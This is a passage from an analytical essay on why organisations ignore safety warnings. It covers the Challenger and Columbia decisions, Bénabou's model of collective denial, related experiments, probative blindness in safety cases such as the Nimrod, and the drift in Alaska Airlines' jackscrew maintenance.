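### Why they kept flying and why nobody stopped them

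Vaughan argues that the cycle persisted partly because of production pressure. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle programme and made efficiency the measure of success, so NASA's leaders sped up the launch schedule to protect their funding. Engineers had also learned in their training and earlier jobs to treat compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of their work. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on O-rings. A booster sank if its parachutes failed, which was expensive, while eroded rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

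People still showed caution under the pressure. NASA postponed launches so often that the press mocked it, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once started a two-month delay themselves.

The remaining part of the theory is *structural secrecy*, Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. Before each launch, a readiness review went up through four levels. Engineers at the lowest level argued for a day over thick packets of charts, but by the top level they had two pages and ten minutes. After the January 1985 flight, the coldest until then, Thiokol warned that the cold had made gas more likely to get past a ring. Its analysis took up 18 pages at a middle level of review, but only one chart at headquarters, which didn't mention temperature. Safety inspectors from outside the project could have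 questioned the decisions, but they relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

These three parts reinforced one another. The schedule made a small fix more attractive than a redesign. When the shuttle came back safely, the small fix became a precedent. Senior managers then heard about the precedent but not the doubts about it, so they had no reason to relax the schedule.

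### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch pad to fall to 22°F overnight and to be about 26°F at launch. On the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and that evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida discussed the launch by telephone.

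Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, argued that cold rubber is too stiff to fill the gap quickly as the joint opens. In Thiokol's 1985 tests, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. Boisjoly also described the soot from the January 1985 flight, which was "jet black" and extended almost a third of the way round one joint. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F.

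Even the engineers who wanted to stop the launch were arguing from precedent, since their recommended minimum of 53°F was only the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. This made the recommendation easy to attack. Somebody pointed out that soot had passed the first ring on the October 1985 flight, at 75°F. Others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not.

Nobody had assembled the better evidence that was available. The managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and among those the damage seemed to occur at any temperature. The Rogers Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Those counts match the commission's own records only if they are limited to the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. With the nozzle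 joints included, ten of the twenty warmer flights had some damage. The link with cold was real, but it was easier to see for someone who already knew which joint to look at.

The Rogers Commission reconstructed what happened next from testimony. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was making up a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

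Four managers made the decision. They reasoned that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the backup would seal if the first ring was slow. Marshall had officially stopped relying on that backup in 1982. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching, and nobody on the line objected. Lund later tried to explain his change of mind: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready.

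### Did managers overrule clear warnings?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their own engineers' advice, to please a major customer. It also criticised Marshall for trying to settle serious problems internally instead of reporting them. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, compared the earlier launch decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival made the next attempt seem safer.

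Vaughan replies that the commission knew the outcome and chose its evidence accordingly. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call, but the commission took public testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. Its members were startled to find "acceptable risk" on the charts for the boosters, but they had not looked at the charts for other parts, which used the same words. A NASA procedure from before the first flight required engineers to decide whether the remaining risks were acceptable. When Boisjoly warned of a "catastrophe" in July 1985, he was using the official label for the failure of any of more than 700 shuttle parts. Most important for her case, the engineers who objected on the night before the launch had themselves written the analyses that declared the earlier erosion acceptable.

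Boisjoly's testimony supports the last point. He told the commission that tests showing good contact in the first fraction of a second had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

Her reading of the memos is less convincing. Vaughan shows that Ray's 1977 memo rejected only the option of doing nothing. But the commission found that Ray also wrote a memo in January 1979, signed by his superior, which called Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable". Boisjoly's July 1985 warning went well beyond an official label, since he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. That October Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, opened a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" He had come to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors. When asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."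 These men were worried before the accident, but in hindsight it is hard to see how many equally worried memos engineers wrote about parts that never failed.

The claim that everyone followed the rules also needs qualifying. Vaughan explains why Mulloy was entitled to waive the launch constraint, but the commission also complained that Marshall had not reported such constraints to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, as NASA's rules required. Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a clerical error that followed a request from Thiokol. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request while still working on a repair, said he did so "because I was asked to do it."

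The evidence hardest to reconcile with Vaughan's view comes from the night before the launch. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, but Reinartz decided not to. At about 11:30 p.m., shortly after the argument with Thiokol ended, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the weather where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known.

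Whether this was suppression depends on what the two men believed. Mulloy testified that the contractor had withdrawn its objection, that no launch rule had been broken, and that his level of management settled many such problems without telling Aldrich. If he was sincere, this was structural secrecy. That is plausible for someone who had accepted O-ring damage for two years, but only his word and Reinartz's support it. Vaughan's theory explains the decisions of 1981 to 1985 much better than a cover-up could, but the evidence from those last few hours fits either explanation.

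When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly raised a more personal objection, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." If training, budgets and procedures produced the decision, it is hard to say how much credit he deserves for resisting it or how much blame Mason deserves for overruling him.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA had another chance to recognise the pattern. Foam from the shuttle's external fuel tank had been breaking off and hitting the vehicle throughout the programme. A list of accident findings published by NASA records seven foam losses from one area, the left bipod ramp, in the 72 missions with usable pictures. NASA had not known about some of these losses.

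In October 2002 a large piece from the same area struck a booster on a flight of the shuttle Atlantis. Spaceflight Now reported that managers ordered engineers to look for a better design but did not classify the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", a label that would have restricted further flights. Flights continued during the redesign, much as they had in 1985. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later linked the managers' choice to a deadline for completing a section of the International Space Station.

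The day after Columbia launched in January 2003, technicians reviewing launch photographs saw that foam had hit the left wing, according to a NASA (2013) teaching case. Besides the three cancelled requests for better pictures, the board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. It found that the schedule and managers' belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle had outweighed engineers' worries. Managers also assumed that nothing could be done for the crew if the wing was damaged, but the board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

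The managers who cancelled the requests expected to see nothing important, and do not seem to have feared what the pictures would show. Columbia is in one respect a worse case than Challenger, because Thiokol had at least calculated a limit for O-ring erosion, whereas the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated foam damage "without sufficient engineering justification".

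The board devoted a chapter of its report to the similarities with Challenger and concluded that the same kind of organisational failure lay behind both accidents. The chapter is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it appears, because she wrote most of it herself, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Robert Hotz, who had served on the Rogers Commission, provided slighter but more independent evidence. In February 2003, when NASA officials still doubted that foam had caused the Columbia accident, he told the Los Angeles Times (*Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*): "They knew they had a problem, but they lived with it."

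### A finding on file that no longer alarms anyone

An independent channel for reporting risks helps less when people have come to accept danger signs as normal than when someone is burying them. NASA headquarters had something close to such a channel on 19 August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall presented the full history of O-ring damage. They called for faster work on a repair but advised that it was safe to keep flying. The next shuttle took off eight days later. The commission later judged that the history was detailed enough to require a repair before that flight.

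In the charts presented to headquarters, the finding was already labelled "acceptable", and a different presenter would have shown the same charts. To notice the drift, someone had to compare the latest damage with the original expectation that gas would never touch the O-rings, rather than with the last flight that returned safely.

That is harder than it sounds, because engineers are supposed to change their expectations when tests go better than they feared. People who normalise a danger think they are learning from experience. An outsider can ask whether they know why the damage has stayed small. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed, so they did not know why.

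At the hearings, Hotz asked Mulloy whether the first erosion had been a bad sign, since nobody had expected any. Mulloy said yes. Hotz then suggested that NASA had raised its criteria for flight as the damage grew. Mulloy asked if he meant the case in which the first ring had never sealed. Hotz said he did, and Mulloy said that was correct.

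## Members who prefer not to know: collective denial as a rational choice

NASA's engineers accepted O-ring damage for reasons they could write down, and a better argument might have changed their minds. Arguments work less well on people who would suffer from believing bad news. An employee whose job, pension and reputation all depend on one company will worry if they conclude that it is in trouble, and may be able to do little about it. They will be tempted to decide that the trouble is exaggerated, particularly if their colleagues seem to think so.

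In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou used a mathematical model to work out when this kind of denial spreads through a group and when it fades. Nobody in the model hides anything or punishes anyone for speaking.

### The choice each member faces

The members of a group share a project, such as a company or a trading strategy. They all see the same signal, which is either good or bad news about it. Each member then accepts the news or, if it is bad, discounts it by forgetting it or explaining it away, consciously or not. Next, each decides whether to work on the project, and lives for a while with hope or dread until the results arrive. The result for member *i* is

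*U* = *θ*[*α*eᵢ + (1 − *α*)e₋ᵢ]

- eᵢ is 1 if the member works on the project and 0 if not, and e₋ᵢ is the average for everybody else.
- *θ* is the value of the project. It is high (*θ*_H) after good news and low (*θ*_L) after bad news, and it can be negative.
- *α* is the share of the member's result that depends on the member's own work. The rest, 1 − *α*, depends on the others.

The model also includes the chance *q* that the news is good, the cost *c* of working, and the value *s* that people place on hopeful expectations. If *s* is 0.25, looking forward to a gain of 10 is worth 2.5 before any gain arrives, and dreading a loss of 10 is worth −2.5.

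A member who accepts bad news can stop working on a bad project but has to live with the dread, while one who dismisses it keeps hoping and carries on with work that does harm. The following example leaves out two parts of the full model, the cost of denial and the discount for later results.

### Five partners and a bad project

Suppose five partners share a project with *θ*_H = 10, *θ*_L = −10, *α* = 0.2, *q* = 0.9, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.25. Each partner who works adds 2 to every partner's result if the project is sound and subtracts 2 if it is not.

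Bénabou assumes that people work if they have heard no news and stop if they are sure the news is bad. The example meets this condition. Without news, a partner's own work brings that partner an average of 1.6, more than its cost of 1. Working brings a loss if the partner is sure the project is unsound.

Now the news is bad. What a partner should do depends on the other four.

| | Partner accepts the news and stops | Partner discounts it and works |
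|---|---|---|
| Other four accept it and stop | 0 | −1 − 2 + 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Other four discount it and work | −8 − 2 = −10 | −1 − 10 + 2 = −9 |

In the top row, a partner who discounts the news loses 1 through the work and 2 through the damage it does, but enjoys hope worth 2.5. That leaves a net loss of 0.5, so accepting the news is better. In the bottom row, the other four partners will cause a loss of 8 whatever this partner does. A partner who accepts the news also suffers dread worth 2, for a total loss of 10. A partner who discounts it loses 10 through the damage and 1 through the work, but enjoys hope worth 2. The net loss is 9, so denial is better. Hope is worth less here than in the top row because people who always discount bad news know that their optimism is weak evidence, and so expect 8 rather than 10.

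Discounting the news lowers the partner's material payoff by 3 in both rows. Among realists, it adds 2.5 of hope, which is too little to offset that loss. Among deniers, it replaces 2 of dread with 2 of hope, a gain of 4, which more than offsets it. Other people's denial makes the truth worse and therefore harder to face, which Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

The same five partners, with the same evidence, can therefore settle into either realism or denial. Nobody gains by switching if all of them face facts, or if none do. With these numbers, both outcomes are possible when *s* is between about 0.19 and 0.30. Below that range the partners always accept bad news, and above it they always discount it. Bénabou's condition for having two stable outcomes is that (1 − *q*)(*θ*_H − *θ*_L) is smaller than (1 − *α*)(−*θ*_L). Roughly, the damage from other people's denial must be large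 compared with the ordinary attraction of believing good news. Here the two sides are 2 and 8, so the condition holds. The model does not determine which outcome a group will reach, but accidents of the group's history might decide it.

Denial is more likely when people's outcomes depend heavily on one another and they cannot easily leave. If each partner ran a separate project of the same kind (*α* = 1), a partner who discounted bad news would lose 11 and gain only 2.5 from hope. Worse news does not reliably end denial. It increases the losses from mistaken work, but it also increases the damage that deluded colleagues do, and Bénabou shows that it can push a previously realistic group into denial.

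Optimism can also be useful. Suppose *θ*_L is 2 instead of −10, so a disappointing project is still worth something. After bad news, each partner who works adds 0.4 to everyone's result, or 2 for the group, but that partner's own 0.4 is less than the cost of 1. A realist among deniers can now expect 1.6 from the others' work, which makes bad news easier to accept. A partner who habitually discounts bad news gains 1.66 from doing so among realists, but only 1.30 among deniers. The partners would still choose denial, but each one's denial reduces what the others gain from it.

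Bénabou calls this case group morale, and a laboratory experiment suggests that it can help. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) used easy and hard quizzes to change how able people believed they were. Overconfident participants worked harder and left less of the work to teammates, and their teams earned more. A company may therefore owe its early success to the same optimism that endangers it once it has grown and its failures can do serious damage.

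### Leaders and dissenters

A deluded manager usually harms employees more than deluded employees harm the manager. Employees can lose their jobs because of a manager's reckless investment, while an employee who works too hard on a doomed project does the manager little harm. When this difference is large enough, the model predicts that employees take their beliefs from the manager but have little effect on what the manager believes. Employees then do best to deny bad news if the manager always denies it, and to accept it if the manager is realistic.

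In Morrison and Milliken's account of organisational silence, employees see a problem and keep quiet about it, whereas in Bénabou's they stop believing there is one. An anonymous survey might reveal the worries of the first group, but the second group would have none to report.

The other consequence is that, before any news arrives, all five partners would agree to protect dissenters who insist on bad news. Each would prefer to belong to a group that faces facts, because collective denial leaves each worse off by 1.35 on average. Of this, 0.9 comes from the one time in ten that the project is bad and they carry on. The other 0.45 is lost when the news is good, because people in a group that never admits bad news cannot fully trust good news.

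Suppose the news was bad, all five partners discounted it and did the work, and somebody then produces the original report. Each partner will lose 10 whatever they do. Listening would replace hope worth 2 with dread worth −2.5, so all five want this dissenter to be quiet. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. If the dissenter speaks before the work is done, the partners ought to listen, since stopping would improve each one's outcome from −9 to 0. But they would all have to stop together, and they may suspect the dissenter's motives.

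### Choosing not to look

Denial starts after the news has arrived, but people can also avoid the news altogether, as some do when they refuse a medical test, even an anonymous one. Bénabou covers this avoidance in a second version of the model, where people dislike learning their fate early and decide whether to look. Nobody in this version forgets or distorts anything.

Avoidance of bad news can spread among colleagues. People who do not check whether a project is bad will carry on with it even if it is, which increases the losses for everyone involved. This makes finding out more frightening, so someone who would have checked if working alone may decide not to.

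Denial and avoidance leave different records. After denial, an investigator should find the warning on file and evidence that people read it. If people avoided the information instead, there is no warning to find because nobody ordered the test. A cancelled test is ambiguous, because the manager may have wanted to keep the result from others or to avoid knowing it personally.

### Do people discount bad news?

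Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave participants several rounds of information about how they ranked in intelligence and physical attractiveness, and paid them to state their beliefs accurately. After good news, participants changed their beliefs about as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. After bad news, they changed their beliefs too little, and some later paid to avoid learning their exact score. Neither pattern appeared in a control group with randomly assigned ranks.

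In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues followed 656 undergraduates who received unreliable feedback on an intelligence test. The students gave good news more weight than bad, and reacted too little to both. In the published version (2022), these biases were much weaker when the task did not reflect on the students.

Both experiments may measure people's wish to protect their self-image more than their fear about their future prospects, which are the subject of Bénabou's model. Barron, in *Belief updating*, did not find the bias for purely financial news. Even for news about ability, the results conflict. Some replications have failed to find the bias, and in one experiment people gave bad news more weight than good.

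*Self-Serving Biases in Beliefs about Collective Outcomes* (Kogan, Schneider and Weber, 2021) reports an experiment that is closer to the model because the outcomes were shared. Most of its 324 student participants worked on a puzzle in groups of six, and each group competed with another for a prize. All members of a group then received the same signal about whether they had won, which was right two times in three. Someone who thought the chances were even should have moved to 67% after a good signal and 33% after a bad one, but by the paper's estimates moved to about 65% and 40%. These estimates leave out people who were nearly certain beforehand. With them included, the difference between reactions to good and bad news could have been due to chance.

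Some groups could also trade an asset that paid out only if their own group had won. After a bad signal, the asset was worth 33 on a scale of 0 to 100 but sold for 64 on average. Trading did not correct the optimism, even though a sceptical member could have profited by selling.

Pride in one's group could still explain this. In *We Are The Champions!* (2015), Cacault and Grieder found a similar bias about the intelligence of randomly assigned groups, even when participants left themselves out of the comparison. But in a second experiment on the reasons for the bias, published in 2025, Kogan and colleagues found that the pleasure of looking forward to a good outcome played a large role, and a larger one than pride. That supports the motive Bénabou assumes. None of these experiments varied whether other people's optimism would harm the participant, though, so they do not test the claim that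 denial is contagious when it harms others and fades when it helps them.

### What mortgage traders did with their own money

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people suspected that Wall Street had sold mortgage securities knowing that house prices would crash. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked at bankers' own homes to infer what they had believed, because their public statements are poor evidence of belief and even their holdings of company shares may reflect loyalty.

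The researchers chose 400 people, mostly mid-level managers, from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of turning loans into securities. They used public records to trace every home these people had bought or sold, and compared their transactions with those of 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

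The managers showed little sign of doing either. In 2005 they bought about 12 second homes or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap with the lawyers could have been. By the end of 2010, buying and selling homes had left the managers 3.8 percentage points worse off than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000. The analysts and the lawyers were each about 2 points worse off by the same measure.

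The people who issued mortgage securities lost 7.2 points, while those who bought them lost 1.6. If inside knowledge had made people wary, the issuers should have lost less than the buyers.

The managers' incomes had risen faster than the analysts', which might explain some of the purchases. But the researchers found little evidence that the managers bought more cautiously relative to their incomes, as people who expected the boom to end should have. The study could not detect other bets against housing, and an average can hide individuals who knew better. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who assembled such securities called them garbage.

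The study is strong evidence against the idea that most of these managers privately expected a crash. It is weaker evidence of denial, because an honest mistake could have led them to buy the same homes. Years of rising prices could have reassured them, much as safe landings reassured NASA. People who were already optimistic about housing may also have been more likely to take these jobs. Bénabou cites other research that comes closer to showing denial. It found that analysts at banks that issued mortgage securities understood fairly well how much a fall in house prices would cost, but thought a fall very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop across the country.

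### Where the model applies

Denial and normalisation of deviance can both explain why nobody is alarmed by a warning on file. One way to distinguish them is to compare people who have the same evidence but different amounts to lose. If experience has made a danger seem normal, people with the same experience should be equally calm. Under denial, those with the most to lose should be the most optimistic, and an outsider with the same file should be more worried. The housing study fits the pattern expected from denial, though the issuers and analysts also differed in ways other than what they had at stake.

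The model is most useful when a warning arrived and fear of punishment cannot explain why nobody acted. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, sent a memo to the chief executive, Kenneth Lay. Edward Gramlich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, took warnings to its chairman, Alan Greenspan. Bénabou notes that both men ignored these warnings, which a leader who wanted the truth would have had reason to welcome. Enron's employees seem not to have expected a collapse either. They kept an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's shares, and most never moved the money, although they could have done so at nearly any point.

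The model applies much less to findings that never circulated, because it assumes that all members see the signal at the start, which means a reporting rate of 100%. The owner of the bus company could not discount the four brake faults that the depot manager withheld, and RusHydro's head office could not deny vibrations that nobody had reported. Denial can still make such suppression easier, because an executive who would rather not know has little reason to ask why the reports have become so favourable.

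## Safety work that cannot deliver bad news

Somebody has to produce a warning before others can hide it, grow used to it or explain it away. Organisations employ inspectors, analysts and auditors to produce warnings. Before many large accidents, these people had worked hard for years, running tests, holding reviews and writing long reports, and their organisations remained confident.

Rae and Alexander argue that some of this work had little chance of changing anyone's mind. Safety work often has two purposes: *assessment*, which means finding out how dangerous a system is, and *assurance*, which means showing other people that it is safe. Regulators tend to assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger, and probative blindness occurs when that assumption is wrong.

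### When a clean result means little

Rae and Alexander set three conditions for probative blindness:

1. Somebody carries out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
2. The people involved intend or believe that it will provide new information about safety.
3. The organisation's beliefs about safety do not change as a result.

A skipped inspection does not count, and neither does a poster about wearing helmets, because nobody expects to learn about risks from a poster. The beliefs that matter are those of the decision-makers, who may never meet the people who did the test.

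These conditions also fit a thorough inspection of a sound bus, which leaves the owner just as confident as before. The difference between a thorough inspection and a useless one is what would have happened if the bus had been faulty. Suppose one bus in ten has corroded brake lines. A mechanic who raises the bus on a lift finds the corrosion nine times in ten, while one who glances underneath with a torch finds it one time in ten. Neither ever reports corrosion on a sound bus. If the mechanic using the lift finds nothing, the chance of corrosion falls from 10% to about 1%, but if the one with the torch finds nothing, it is still about 9%.

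Both mechanics write "brakes inspected, no fault found". An owner who assumes they used the lift will badly underestimate the danger, even though nobody has lied and every finding has reached the owner. Repeating the inspection will not help if the torch can never reach the corrosion.

### Four accidents

Rae and Alexander studied four accidents in which, according to existing accounts, people's beliefs about safety had played a large part. They listed every safety activity in the official reports and supporting documents, then excluded those that had never taken place, had changed people's beliefs without leading to effective action, had never been meant to reveal anything, or had no connection with the cause of the accident. They counted the rest as cases of probative blindness.

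Two lithium-ion batteries on Boeing 787s failed within nine days in January 2013. In 2006 their manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had driven a nail through a battery cell and concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others. It properly documented only one such test, on a development battery that was cooler than the maximum operating temperature. The contractor Thales relied on this conclusion in its risk calculations, Boeing relied on Thales, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's analysis without finding the problem. The approvals all depended on the nail test, although they looked like several layers of support. GS Yuasa also scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles, but the resolution was too low to show either.

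On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the tests did produce bad news. The crew checked the cement seal in the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe, which should have stayed low if the seal was sound. The pressure rose in three successive tests. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" squeezing the pipe, and repeated the test on a smaller pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they accepted the seal, although the drill pipe pressure was still high. The well blew out that day and killed 11 people.

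In February 2009, industry representatives told officials working on the Australian government's home insulation programme that people in New Zealand had died installing foil insulation. Officials and consultants then held workshops on the programme's risks. Their concerns about training and workplace safety faded after the workshops and were missing from the final list of risks. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them electrocuted through metal staples in the foil. The consultants later said they had only run the process and were not experts in the risks, while the department's staff said they had hired the consultants as the experts.

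Rae and Alexander used these cases and a fourth, Columbia, to identify four ways in which safety work fails to change beliefs. Analysts may miss a hazard or misjudge it, as GS Yuasa did. They may find a problem but blame the test, as the rig's crew did. Managers may examine unwelcome results more critically than welcome ones. Doubts about a result may also disappear as people report it up the organisation, as happened during Columbia's last flight.

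They also suggest seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

- people already believe strongly that the system is safe;
- they care more about complying with a procedure than about safety;
- they count an analysis as successful if it finds no problems;
- managers want certainty and reassurance;
- analysts lack the skills, information or methods they need;
- safety staff work apart from designers and operators;
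- acting on a bad result would be expensive or embarrassing.

A good injury record can reassure people about the wrong danger, because the number of slips and falls is little guide to whether a well will hold. On the day of the blowout, people on Deepwater Horizon held a ceremony to celebrate seven years without a lost-time accident. People at BP's Texas City refinery had taken similar comfort from a good injury record before the refinery exploded in 2005.

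Rae and Alexander present these conditions as cautious hypotheses. They chose large disasters because the evidence was plentiful, did not compare them with smaller projects, and accepted the causes given in official reports. They also think the conditions are present in many, perhaps most, organisations that run dangerous systems. If so, we cannot use the conditions to predict which of these organisations will have an accident. They propose testing the hypotheses by studying organisations that have had no accident and counting how often their safety work changes a design or a way of operating.

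### The Nimrod was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto hot pipes. The fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Eighteen months earlier, the aircraft's manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had completed a *safety case* for the Nimrod. A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

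In the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It also missed the fire risks from the hot pipes and from equipment added for mid-air refuelling. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified these risks and prevented the loss.

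According to Rae and Alexander, the people involved saw the safety case as a chance to set out evidence for their existing confidence in the aircraft. Its 30 years of flying gave them some basis for that confidence. But the aircraft was ageing and engineers had modified it extensively, so its past flights were a poor guide to its current condition. Nobody had monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed earlier failures of the hot-air ducts, which might have shown how its condition had changed.

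The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) reports that she wants developers to try to show when a system would become unsafe. Haddon-Cave similarly proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". Rae and Alexander thought the new name would cause confusion but agreed that a different aim would lead to different findings.

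Even an honest safety case needs very good evidence, because doubts about its parts add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a small part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The argument had seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each one. If the components are independent and all must hold, 95% confidence in each gives only about 70% confidence in the conclusion.

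The Nimrod's managers had also received a warning in 1998. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, describes a review of the fleet that reported falling experience, too few staff and a growing threat to safe standards. Those who discussed the review dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry then told its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20%, and it stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. George Baber, who led the Nimrod project team, said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of senior oversight above him.

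The 1998 warning reached people who could have acted on it, and they rejected it, so it was not suppressed in the sense used here. But calling the whole affair an honest mistake would be too generous. Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

### How Alaska Airlines came to grease a screw less often

On 31 January 2000 Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California and killed all 88 people on board. A long screw called a jackscrew turned inside a nut to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. The nut's thread had worn away, which left the aircraft uncontrollable.

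Mechanics guarded against this by greasing the screw to slow the wear and periodically measuring how loosely the nut fitted. The intervals below, in flight hours, come from *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash.

| Year | Time between greasings | Time between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 500 hours | 5,000 hours (set in 1985) |
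| 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months, about 6,400 hours |
| 1991 | 1,200 hours | no change |
| 1994 | 1,600 hours | no change |
| 1996 | 8 months, about 2,550 hours | 30 months, about 9,550 hours |

The aircraft's designers had originally specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours. By 1996 the manufacturer recommended greasing every 3,600 hours, so Alaska could point out that it was greasing more often than it had to. But the committee that set the 3,600-hour interval had not considered the original one, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change.

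In 1996, Alaska Airlines supported its request to check jackscrew wear less often with the maintenance histories of five aircraft. The check was part of a larger maintenance package, and nobody assessed it separately. The NTSB found that the airline and the FAA had apparently considered the lack of any significant history of jackscrew problems sufficient reason to extend the interval. Less frequent checks would then have produced even fewer reports of problems.

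The two extensions also made each other more dangerous. One missed greasing leaves the screw without fresh grease for 1,000 hours at 500-hour intervals, but for about 5,100 hours at 2,550-hour intervals. In September 1997 mechanics measured the wear on this aircraft at 0.040 inches, exactly the limit. A repeat measurement gave 0.033 inches, and the aircraft returned to service. Its next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash. Under the manufacturer's recommended maximum interval, mechanics would have checked it at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash.

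In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker describes *drift into failure*, a slow movement towards the edge of what is safe, in steps that each make sense to the people taking them. An airline, for example, can easily measure the money it saves by greasing a part less often, but not the safety it gives up. If nothing goes wrong, the airline treats the longer interval between greasings as the starting point for the next extension.

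Dekker argues that better incident reporting would not have helped. Mechanics greased the screw at night from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through panels barely large enough for one hand. They measured wear with a homemade tool, and the results varied widely. They had always done the job this way, so they saw nothing to report. Nobody required them to keep track of the measurements, so the airline had no record of how quickly the thread was wearing.

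Dekker's account of drift, in which nobody broke any rules, does not explain why Alaska did so much worse than other airlines. After the crash, the FAA ordered an inspection of similar aircraft across the country. Six of Alaska's 34 aircraft failed, or about 18%, compared with 16 of 1,073 elsewhere, or 1.5%, according to The Seattle Times' *Did Alaska Airlines' `can-do' ethic go too far?* (2000). A federal grand jury was already investigating the airline's maintenance base in Oakland, California. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that some other airlines greased the jackscrew every 500 hours. Those airlines had the same regulator and faced similar pressure to save money.

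Dekker also criticises the NTSB for looking for failures that are obvious only in hindsight. The NTSB found that FAA supervision of Alaska had been deficient for at least several years, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002). Both accounts can be partly right. Gradual approval explains how the intervals became so long, but the condition of the recovered screw suggests that mechanics did not grease it properly when it was last due.

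### The confidence trap

*The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* (2024) describes a computer simulation of how an operator, such as an airline, and its regulator can drift into disaster together. *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission* describes five feedback loops in the model.

The process starts with ordinary learning. Engineers study common failures and improve the safety guidelines, so these failures become rarer.

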